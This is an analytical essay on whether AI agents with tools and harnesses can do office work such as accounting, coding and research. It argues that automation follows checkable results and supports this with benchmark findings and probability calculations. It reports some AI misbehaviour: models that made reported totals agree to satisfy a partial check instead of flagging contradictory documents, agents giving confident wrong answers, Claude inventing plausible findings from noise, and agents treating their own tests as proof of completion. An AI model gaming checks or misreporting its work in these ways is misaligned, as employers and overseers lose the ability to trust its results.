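# Can an AI agent with tools and time do a knowledge worker's job when the model alone cannot? The part played by checkable results

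## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing how text tends to continue. On its own, it can only answer a request by continuing the text. Developers now routinely connect such a model to other software so that it can open files, run calculations, use the results and keep working for hours. They sell the combination as an "agent" that can do office work such as bookkeeping, financial analysis or programming. People disagree about how much of that work agents will take over. One answer is that agents will take over the work whose results someone can easily check, and lag on the rest.

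### One reconciliation, two ways of doing it

Accountants spend part of every month on reconciliation, comparing two records of the same money and explaining any difference. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of month-end bookkeeping, includes a reconciliation task at an invented law firm. The firm pays certain costs on its clients' behalf and expects some of that money back. It should record the recoverable costs as an asset and the rest as expenses. The task is to confirm that the ledger of these advances agrees with the firm's main books and that each cost is recorded in the right place. The firm has 90 files, and the request doesn't specify which ones to use.

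A language model given only that request can only explain how reconciliation works, because it does not have the ledgers. Someone could paste the documents into the prompt. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly that with other invented businesses. Each prompt contained the text of the invoices, bank statements and contracts, and the model had to return the journal entries and a finished balance sheet in one reply. The best of six models, all since superseded, got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheet was right in only 7% of cases, but when the researchers ran its journal entries through a correct ledger program, the resulting balance sheet was right in 47%, so the model often went wrong only in combining the entries.

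Tumpati and colleagues then gave three of the models feedback and one chance to revise. A program replayed each model's entries, compared the resulting totals with the model's reported balance sheet, and returned the differences without revealing any correct figures. Exact accuracy rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

At the law firm, Benchek and colleagues followed an agent built on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 through 19 turns and 41 tool calls. It listed the files, read the workpapers, filtered the ledger and wrote a short script to look for misplaced costs on other cases. It then correctly reported that the ledger and the books both stood at $0.00 and so agreed. But it missed the error the task was about. The firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when it should have recorded them as recoverable. The agent had found the bills but never opened the addendum that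 authorised the recovery, and it took the zero balance as a sign that nothing needed correcting.

This was one run by one model from mid-2026. The best score on the benchmark has since risen from 56.4% to 71.5% of grading criteria, though on a revised set of tasks, according to *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the current leaderboard from Mercor, which built the benchmark. The mistake is still instructive because the agent did recheck its work. It found that the two totals agreed, but they would have agreed whether or not the fees were in the right account.

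### Terms

A *bare model* is a language model answering from its prompt alone, with no tools and no chance to act and see the result. The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages what text it sees, runs its actions and decides when it stops. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes it as ordinary code wrapped around the model. An *agent* is a model and a harness working on a task over many steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses the terms in the same way and treats "scaffold" as a synonym for harness. Other writers use these terms more loosely, so the model-hosting company Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to clear up the confusion.

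A *check* is any procedure for telling whether a piece of work is right or good enough, and a *verifier* is the program, model or person that carries it out. Anthropic notes that programs are fast, cheap and consistent but can reject a valid answer that arrives in an unexpected form. A *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's work, can handle open-ended answers, but its grades vary from run to run and need calibrating against people's. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive.

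Verifiers also make mistakes, and the serious kind is accepting bad work as good. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of bad work that gets through. Benchek and colleagues graded their agents with a model judge and a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for each task. Of 867 criteria that human experts had marked as unmet, the judge passed 28, a false acceptance rate of about 3%. That is very good, but the experts had already done every task themselves and written the expected figures into the rubric. An employer handing over new work doesn't have those figures. A task has a *verifiable outcome* when someone can check cheaply, quickly and with few errors whether the result is correct.

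*Run time* is when an agent works on a given task, as opposed to when developers train its model. The FinBalance revision happened at run time, so it changed the answer without changing the model. Developers improve the system itself between tasks, often by *hill-climbing*, which means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. A team might reword the instructions in its harness, rerun fifty test tasks and keep the new wording if more of them pass. *Reinforcement learning* changes the model. The model makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, described this kind of training, with automatically checkable rewards on tasks such as maths and code puzzles, as the major new stage in building models that year. According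 to Karpathy, the models learned to break problems into intermediate steps without being taught to do so directly.

### What it would mean to replace someone

People who argue about replacing knowledge workers often mean different things. The most modest claim is that an agent finishes one task to the standard of a paid professional, but that could mean doing it once or doing it every time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. The gap can be wide. On the accounting benchmark, the highest share of tasks any model solved at least once in eight attempts was 21.5%, while the highest share any model solved all eight times was 2.6%.

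Doing a whole job is harder than doing its tasks separately. Benchek and colleagues left out any task that required asking a colleague a question, though they acknowledge that staff accountants constantly have to judge when to ask one. The order of the work matters too. Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues, whose theory the economist Brad DeLong quotes in *“Clever Hans” at Speed*, treat work as a sequence of steps that firms group into tasks and jobs. They find that AI tends to do adjacent steps in unbroken chains, and that it does less of a job when human steps separate the ones that suit it. So a count of the steps an agent can do will overstate how much of the job it can take.

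The employer cares about a third thing, whether the agent is still cheaper after someone has been paid to supervise it. Salapa (2026), in *kw-bench*, a test built on an invented company's tax records, reports that an agent rebuilt five years of value-added tax in about 25 minutes for about $6. Salapa estimates that this work takes a team of specialists weeks. The $6 does not include the time of the person who has to sign the result. If a controller at the law firm had to redo the reconciliation to find out whether it hid a $23,500 error, the agent would have saved the firm very little.

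Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew similar distinctions for programming in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*. He said that a model writing 90% of the lines of code is a long way from it doing 90% of an engineer's tasks, and further still from demand for engineers falling by 90%, though he expects all three to happen.

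### The argument from checking

The case for tying automation to checkable results runs as follows.

1. What an AI system can do at work depends on the model and its harness together.
2. Agents improve by attempt and correction, both at run time and while developers are building them.
3. Correction needs a reliable check. Without one, neither the agent nor its developers can tell an improvement from a mere change.
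4. Much of real work has no cheap check.
5. So automation should run ahead where results are checkable and lag elsewhere.

Support for these is uneven. On the first, Salapa put one mid-range model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, into four harnesses and gave each two hours on the tax case. Two scored a little over half marks and two scored zero. Each harness had only one run, Salapa wrote one of the two better ones, and the two that failed were products that Anthropic and OpenAI had designed around their own models. With a leading model, the two harnesses he tried both got nearly perfect scores. Benchek and colleagues found a much smaller difference between harnesses, with one built for accounting beating a plain loop by 1.2 percentage points on average. The premise still holds, because every one of these systems needed some harness to open a file at all, but the benefit of a better harness seems to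 vary a great deal.

FinBalance supports the second and third premises but also complicates the third. Feedback on errors helped much more than extra tries. In 45 cases where one model's entries were right but its balance sheet was wrong, having the ledger program pick from three new drafts repaired 29%, while letting the model revise once after seeing the differences repaired 84%. But some of the document bundles contained deliberate contradictions, and the right response to those was to flag the problem and produce no balance sheet. The same feedback made models worse at this, by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The program reported only that totals disagreed, and the models responded by making them agree. A check that covers only part of a task can therefore make a model do worse on the rest.

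The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is a claim about how much work is of a certain kind. Examples can illustrate that claim but can't settle it. The tax case was solvable, Salapa writes, because an earlier adviser had filed returns that the specialists could test their figures against. The same specialists described another case, in which a client handed over all its bookings and asked why certain accounts had turned positive. They had no figure to check an explanation against, and in their view a model's first answer was as valid as its fifteenth. Salapa left that case out of the benchmark because he had no way to grade it. Other benchmark builders have good reason to do the same, and if they do, published scores will tend to come from work whose results can be checked.

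The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that skill gained on checkable work does not carry over to other work. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks where beyond maths and coding a machine can grade the answers to hard problems, and how far progress there will spill over into other tasks. The AI researcher Jason Wei has since named the link between checkability and training "verifier's law".

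### Dube's unpublished findings and DeLong's horse

The economist Arin Dube summarized the argument in a July 2026 post, which DeLong republished. He wrote that agents are highly effective when the code has a target to reproduce, such as an earlier result or a chart of known data. Without a target, the output can be a mess, "and whether it's a mess is largely unknown" until someone spends a lot of time finding out. He knows many researchers with "boatloads" of AI-coded early findings that they have not released because gaining any confidence in them would take so long. He thinks interim checks and milestones are of limited help, and would rather people use the tools for narrow tasks with verifiable results.

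This testimony about colleagues isn't backed by a count. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski shows the mechanism on a small scale. He gave Claude a dataset of pure noise, and it returned spurious findings, a plausible story for each, and some compelling graphs. He knew the findings were false only because he knew the data were noise.

A paper by Serafin Grundl, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), provides evidence on the other side. Agents and human economists did the same exercises in estimating cause and effect, and neither group had an answer key. Their median estimates were similar, but the humans' estimates had wider tails. Agreement does not make either group right, though. The paper also found that the agents' submissions ranked above the humans', but AI reviewers did the ranking, and they are the kind of verifier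 in question.

DeLong compares a language model in a harness to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do sums by stamping its hoof. He writes that the horse could not add, but the horse and a human together could, because the horse stamped and the human, who knew the answer, became excited when the count was right. He thinks the model and harness work the same way, but much faster. In his view, the model will quickly reach a right answer if it has a test of correctness, but flails without one. He makes an exception for work where nobody minds mediocre output, such as boilerplate.

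The comparison is right that the knowledge of success lies outside the model, but it understates the model's contribution in two ways. First, the audience already knew the sum, so the horse's answer was no use to them, whereas people can write a software test before anyone has written the program it confirms. Second, stamping until someone reacts works only when the answer is a small number. A five-year tax reconstruction has far too many wrong answers for blind trial, so the model has to propose good candidates before any check can help.

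### The rival view

If proposing good candidates is a skill, it may keep improving. The main rival view builds on this possibility and holds that as general models get better, they will acquire judgement and the check will matter less. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that someone can verify to tasks that nobody can. He compares this to the history of language models. Early ones learned from a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other text, and models became broader when developers trained them on a wide range of internet text. He thinks reinforcement learning is repeating the pattern, from maths contests to code to many other kinds of work. Amodei sells these models, and he offered no figures for the claim. He still has doubts about planning a Mars mission, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel.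 In the bad case he described, models master everything verifiable and carry much of that skill, but not all of it, over to other tasks.

Patel asked him why verification should come up at all if models really generalise, since people get good at things with and without a verifiable reward. Nine months earlier, in May 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel that models do well when someone can give them a good feedback loop and struggle when nobody can. Both men work at Anthropic, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether the models changed between the two conversations or only the emphasis did.

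Two other pieces of evidence favour the rival view, though neither is conclusive. When Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 failures by the three best models in the accounting test, 53 were reasoning failures and none involved the use of tools. Typically the agent had the right documents but applied the wrong rule. Benchek and colleagues expect progress to come mainly from better models. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, follows 12 models from a three-year span through one hard-to-verify research task. Pass-or-fail judgements hid steady partial progress. The earliest attempts were so far off that there would have been nothing to check, so to some extent a task becomes checkable only once models are good enough to attempt it.

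The two camps are partly answering different questions. Amodei is talking about how good the work will be, and Dube about whether anyone can tell how good it is. Suppose a better model cuts the share of bad reconciliations from one in two to one in fifty. That would solve most of the quality problem, but the firm still couldn't pick out the bad reconciliation just by looking at all fifty. Whether it can accept that depends on how much the error would cost and how much it would cost to find.

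## What tools, files and a harness add to a model

On work that involves opening files or running programs, a model does far better with a harness than without one. Switching from one working harness to another usually matters much less, though some studies have found large gaps there too. People who argue about how much of an agent's skill comes from the model often confuse these two comparisons.

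### One turn of the loop

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simple harness and the task of translating proofs from advanced mathematics courses into Lean, a programming language whose core program checks every logical step. A run starts when the harness sends the model its *context*, a block of text containing the task, some instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message requesting an action such as opening a file or testing a fragment of proof. The model cannot carry out the action itself, so the harness does so in a sealed-off workspace, adds the result (such as the file's text or an error message from Lean) to the context, and sends the whole context back. The model then writes its next call based on that result. The loop stops when the model calls the tool that submits its work or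 when the run has used up its $200 budget.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, survey agent systems and divide the harness's work into six parts: showing the model its surroundings, choosing what goes into the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and notes, and checking or blocking the model's proposed actions. The loop separates an agent from a fixed script, which follows the same steps whatever the results.

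### What each part repairs

Search can supply facts that a model lacks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how much search adds by taking search tools away from agents. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 from memory and gained 49.4 points from searching. MiniMax M2.5, which had the highest score from memory, gained 28.5. So a good score on a search benchmark partly reflects what the model already knew.

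Models also make mistakes in long calculations. With code execution, they can have a program do the arithmetic, as the ledger program did in the FinBalance tests. *E-Bench* (2026), which compared agents with and without code execution on multi-step product tasks, found that one block of code could also replace a long string of separate tool calls with no loss of accuracy.

Memory is a harder problem because a model retains nothing between calls. The harness has to resend anything the model still needs, and the context has a maximum length. When one of Arnal and colleagues' runs approached that length, the harness replaced the history with a summary and left the files as they were. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 180 of the 341 problems, 79 of them before its first summary. GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most problems (281), never needed a summary in a successful run.

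Summaries can also hurt performance. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added parts to a bare-bones harness one at a time and tested each on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Compressing the context lowered two models' scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. They suspect that the summaries lost requirements the agent needed later. The result probably differs from that of the mathematical runs because those would have had to stop without compression, while these agents could have carried on.

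When a job is too big for one context, a harness can start sub-agents, which are copies of the model that each start with a fresh context, do one part of the job and report back. In the same tests, sub-agents with roles fitted to the task raised the two scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, the largest gain from any single component. These sub-agents studied how the original program behaves, compared the new program's output with the original's, and reviewed the final submission. Sub-agents with generic roles such as "architecture design" made the results worse. Adding dedicated tools for reading and editing files to a plain command line raised the scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points.

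Some programs have no text interface, so the harness sends the model a picture of the screen and turns its replies into clicks and keystrokes. *GoldiBench* (2026) tested agents on professional editing tasks using both this method and direct commands. In one set of tasks, the agents already had the right editing tools and only had to work out how much of each effect to apply to turn a starting file into a target, but they mostly failed. Giving them the application's manual changed no model's pass rate, and reference examples raised only GPT-6.1's, from 17% to about 25%. A harness gives a model the means to operate software, but judging the result is a separate skill that the harness doesn't supply.

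### The same model with and without tools

Arnal and colleagues also tested what a harness adds. On the 230 problems with a single gap to fill, they gave two models the full problem and the textbook's proof in one request, with no tools and no chance to revise. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of them and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 3. As agents, the same models solved 163 and 148.

That comparison changes several things at once, because the agents also had many more turns and far more computing power available. A follow-up on 72 problems kept the loop and the $200 budget but removed individual tools.

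| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 36–38 | 43–44 |
| No search of the Lean library | 35 | 44 |
| No scratchpad for testing fragments | 36 | 45 |
| No building of the whole project | 24 | 39 |
| Neither way of running Lean | 1 | 4 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

The agents failed nearly every task when they could not run their work and see the errors, even though they still had files, a loop and a large budget. Most of the harness's benefit here came from letting the agents check their work.

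Lean is an extreme case, though. Its checks are almost perfectly reliable, and it rejects a whole proof over one misspelled name, which makes success very hard for a model with only one attempt. Tools have helped less on professional questions that require a reasoned written answer. *PRBench* (2025) tested five models on hard finance and law questions, with and without web search. In finance, search raised Grok 4 Fast's score from 0.314 to 0.333 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.266 to 0.207, mainly because models relied on the sources they found instead of building a coherent answer. Adding a code interpreter brought a further gain in only one case. These were single runs of models that are now old, and a model graded the answers. Still, it makes sense that tools add little when there is nothing to run and no file to open.

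### Documents, examples and unwritten rules

Search and file tools are only useful if there is something to find. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) show how much it matters what the tools can find. They asked one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, for a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had tried in a cell and that a laboratory could make.

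With web search alone, the agent took a minute to propose a compound already in the literature, with a recipe adapted from a related one. When it also had the group's database of computed crystals and its prediction models, it found a less obvious candidate, but its synthesis plan relied on temperatures from a 1992 paper it could not open. Finally, the group gave it everything, including a table of 17.4 billion computed reactions, written procedures and the group's own rules of thumb. The agent dropped its first choice because the reaction would release too little energy to give a clean product. It picked another compound and specified the ingredients, a crucible that would not react with them, and the furnace temperatures. The group later calculated how the compound absorbs light, and the agent's estimate was within the expected error.

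Each condition had a single run, and Pires and colleagues report no laboratory test of the recipe. Removing the reaction table also removed the written procedures, so the effect of the table can't be separated from that of the procedures. The resources also weren't enough for the agent to choose the right compound. It had asked for a better calculation before any experiment. In a follow-up conversation, that calculation showed that its preferred compound was unsuitable for a solar cell and that its backup was the better candidate.

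Public reference material seems to add much less. In Arnal and colleagues' tests, models opened the textbook in more than 93% of the runs where they had it, but Claude Opus 5 solved 204 problems with the book and 200 without it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave agents the official documentation for business software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better overall without the documentation, which on the code-hosting platform GitLab roughly doubled the cost and left accuracy unchanged. The models had probably already learned much of this material, and the software may also have been easy to learn by trial and error.

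A model can't already know a firm's private habits. *Era by Eon* (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers depend on which of several conflicting records the company relies on. In one case, a field in the customer database identified the authoritative record, and Claude Fable 5.1 found it every time. In two others, nothing identified it, and the agent had to notice that one project had stopped changing on a certain day, or that only one proposal's price guarantee covered the date of signing. Across 72 runs on these two questions, twelve agents produced only one correct answer. Code helped greatly on questions that needed calculation but didn't help on these two. The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls on these two than on any other question and never declined to answer, which suggests that they found a plausible figure and stopped.

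The missing knowledge in those cases would fit in a sentence or two, and a note supplying it would have fixed the answer without a verifier. This is good evidence that missing context explains some failures that might look like a lack of checks. But someone has to know that the note is needed, and nothing in a confident wrong answer shows that it is. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that agents missing this knowledge guess, invent the names of services and follow generic procedures, and that the failed attempts then fill up the context window. Senior staff, whose time is the most expensive, end up correcting the agent one mistake at a time.

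Writing such knowledge down helps. *SkillsBench* (2026) gave agents short written procedures for 87 tasks, and pass rates rose by an average of 16.6 points across 18 combinations of model and harness, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.7% with the procedures, while the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 22.0% without them. In that version, focused guidance of moderate length raised results by 18.8 points, but exhaustive documentation lowered them by 2.9. Procedures that the models wrote for themselves did not help (−1.3 points), so at least for the models of that time, the useful knowledge had to come from people who already knew how to do the job.

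### How much the choice of harness matters

On the Lean problems, a harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 3% to 71%. Replacing Arnal and colleagues' plain loop with Claude Code, a commercial product, raised the number of problems Claude Opus 5 solved from 211 to 218, out of 341. On most of the problems that only Claude Code solved, the plain loop had followed the same mathematical approach but stopped too early. Benchek and colleagues found a similarly small gain from a specialised harness in accounting. Other comparisons have found much larger gains.

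Some of the best-known comparisons of harnesses use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software, with hidden tests to grade the repairs. In results that Guo and colleagues compiled, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 23.2% in one harness and 38.8% in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and the lowest score was Opus 4's. Guo and colleagues warn that the entries differ in model version, settings and allowed retries, so these ranges do not isolate the harness's effect. They also don't show that a more elaborate harness is better. GPT-4o's best result came from Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of locating a fault, repairing it and testing the repair, with no open-ended loop.

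Hu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by running the same ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent, which offers little beyond a command line, and in OpenCode, a full product. On 300 bug repairs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for Qwen3-Max to 2.7 for the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. DeepSeek's weakest model gained little, its middle models gained more, and its strongest gained 0.6 points. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where models write a large program from nothing. Only the newest models gained consistently from the elaborate harness there, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. Writing a large program leaves more for the harness to organise than bug repair, which follows a routine that newer models can manage without help, perhaps because developers have trained them on so much of it.

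Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, also expected stronger models to depend less on the harness, and registered that prediction before collecting data. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses: a simple loop, one that plans before acting, and one with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. The prediction failed, and on the harder questions Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% in the harness with separate roles.

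That 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's service. Counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Part of the gap may also come from the tools, because the simple loop had a web browser where the other two harnesses had a search function. Those two harnesses shared a tool set, so comparing them is fairer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the fault did not affect, scored 86.0% in one and 75.2% in the other. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning throughout, which may have made an explicit plan more valuable than it would be in normal use.

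At the other end, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models with publicly available weights in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. The harness's small share doesn't show that it is unimportant, since the model's share is also small and the choice of model is still widely considered important.

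Part of the disagreement arises because a large gap in percentage points can be a small share of variance. Suppose two harnesses, used equally often, succeed 84% and 56% of the time, as in Starace's widest gap. The pass-or-fail outcomes then have a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and the 28-point difference between the harnesses contributes only 0.14² ≈ 0.02, or about 9%. Dan and colleagues' gaps were also small in points for GLM-5.3 (0.9) and Kimi K3 (1.7), although Inkling's was 7.5. All three models were solving 84% to 98% of the tasks, which leaves little room for a harness to matter. The gap was larger on the 51 hardest tasks, where Inkling solved 21 in one harness and 32 in another.

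Averages can also hide differences between models, because the same harness can suit one model and hamper another. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four models on scientific research tasks in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points lower. The average scores across all four models differed by less than 0.1 points between the two harnesses.

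*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined records of individual runs to find out why a model's results depend on its harness. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands harness and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. One cause was that PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so when a command hangs, the model gets no sign that anything is wrong. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits. Another cause was that OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, which stopped 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete request to edit a file. The models started almost all repairs themselves, so the most important factor was whether the harness reported failures in a form they could use. Models did not reliably do best in their own developer's harness.

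The choice of harness also affects cost, sometimes more than it affects the score. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it solved fewer tasks. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for) per solved task in one harness as in another, with nearly the same accuracy.

Very small models may depend most on the harness. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) built a harness for models that run on a laptop. A Gemma model of about two billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 in it and 0.271 in the best of three alternative harnesses, where it usually failed by abandoning a task or never starting it. When the model signals that it has finished, Mingbird inspects the working folder and does not accept this if, for example, a required file is missing. Switching off most of these completion checks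 lowered scores by 0.152, and putting the same instruction in the prompt did not make up for the loss. Many of the remaining failures among the much larger models that Li and colleagues studied also came at the point of finishing, when an agent took its own test as proof that the work was done.

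## What extra time buys, and why it depends on a check

An agent with hours to spend on a task can start over as often as its budget allows and hand in one of the results, or it can keep working on a single attempt and repair its mistakes. Simple probability shows how much each approach could achieve. Both depend heavily on how often bad work goes unnoticed.

### Many attempts, one answer

Suppose an agent has probability p of completing a task correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99.4% chance in a hundred.

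Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this effect with models that are now old. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Five attempts per bug by the DeepSeek model solved more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

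Those figures count a bug as fixed if any of the attempts passed the project's tests, so the same tests both selected the repair and graded it. The MATH benchmark's word problems had no such tests for selecting an answer. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting answers by majority voting and with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. The share of problems for which these methods picked a right answer rose, at best, from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it can't find a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts, however many attempts are made.

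Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the model had reached the right final answer to easier problems. The reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them, even on the problems that the model rarely got right. A better verifier might therefore have been able to identify correct answers by checking the reasoning.

### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Now suppose the agent keeps trying until a verifier accepts something. The verifier accepts good work with probability s and bad work with probability f, the false acceptance rate. On any one attempt, the agent produces good work that the verifier accepts with probability ps, and bad work that it accepts with probability (1 − p)f. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

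ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.05, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. Allowing more attempts makes the verifier more likely to accept something (here it takes about seven attempts on average), but the accepted answer is still wrong about two times in three, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right for some other values, with s still at 0.9.

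| Chance that one attempt succeeds | f = 10% | f = 3% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 61% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

A stricter verifier helps most in the top row, where nearly everything it checks is bad. But the first column shows that a better model can make up for a lax verifier, which supports the view that checks will matter less as models improve.

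Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested the effect of false acceptances on short programming exercises. They reran programs that had passed an exercise's original tests on a much larger set of tests. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, also cut off their decimals, but it had passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false passes, and many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

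Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm of accepting a wrong program against the benefit of accepting a right one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best policy for all four models they examined was to stop after at most five attempts, even if attempts were free. When the harm was large enough, the best policy was to make no attempts at all.

An extra attempt can do harm even when it is free, because tasks differ in difficulty. The formula, which gives the same 32% for every attempt, does not account for this. In a model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The verifier accepts all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. This falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third,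 because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is a hard one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts rechecked accepted answers and found more false ones among problems that had needed more attempts.

Better models are wrong less often, so more of their accepted work is right, but their remaining mistakes can be harder to catch. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the original tests for the same programming exercises accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong program probably handles the ordinary cases and fails on an unusual one the tests miss. So an employer who measured a verifier's false acceptance rate on last year's model can't assume it still holds for a newer one.

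### Fifty steps in a row

Many office tasks are long chains of steps, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all of them right 7.7% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

Suppose the agent notices 90% of its errors and redoes the step whenever it notices one. On each try, it does the step correctly with probability 0.95 and makes an error it misses with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Otherwise it tries again. It eventually gets the step right with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.005), or about 99.5%. This is the earlier formula for a verifier, applied to one step. The whole task now succeeds 77% of the time, although the model still has a 95% chance of doing a step correctly on any one try.

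If the agent notices only half its errors, the figure is 27%. A model that made half as many errors but noticed none would reach 28%. On a long task, then, catching mistakes and avoiding them have similar effects, which is one reason it is hard to tell from a benchmark score which has improved. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) thought both had. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, they estimated how long a software task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, before an agent's success rate drops to 50%. That length had been doubling about every seven months, mainly, they thought, because agents had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

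They also found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was about five times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. If the chance of failure were constant for each minute of work, it would be only about three times shorter. The larger gap suggests that some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length, and a model that treats all steps as identical doesn't account for this.

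*Rethinking Verifiability*, a personal blog post, points out that parts of a problem can be easier to verify than the whole, and that an agent can build its own checks for them as it works. It might write tests for one function of a program, or recompute a column of figures by a second method. This helps most when every step has some check. The law firm's agent could check its totals but not where the fees belonged. If a task has fifty steps, and one is a judgement that the agent gets right half the time and cannot check, the whole task will succeed at most half the time, however carefully the agent does the other forty-nine.

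### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that attempts are independent, and they usually aren't. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give a 96% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Iyengar used the success rate on each problem separately and calculated 61%. The figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped little because it mostly failed on the same problems. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time on half its tasks and never on the other half, its average is 5%, but a hundred attempts will solve about 50% of the tasks, not the 99.4% that the average implies.

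Verifiers can also miss the same errors. A third of the wrong answers in another set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight model judges, so asking more judges mostly repeated the mistake. Similarly, an agent that misreads an instruction during a long task is likely to misread it again when it redoes the step or checks the result.

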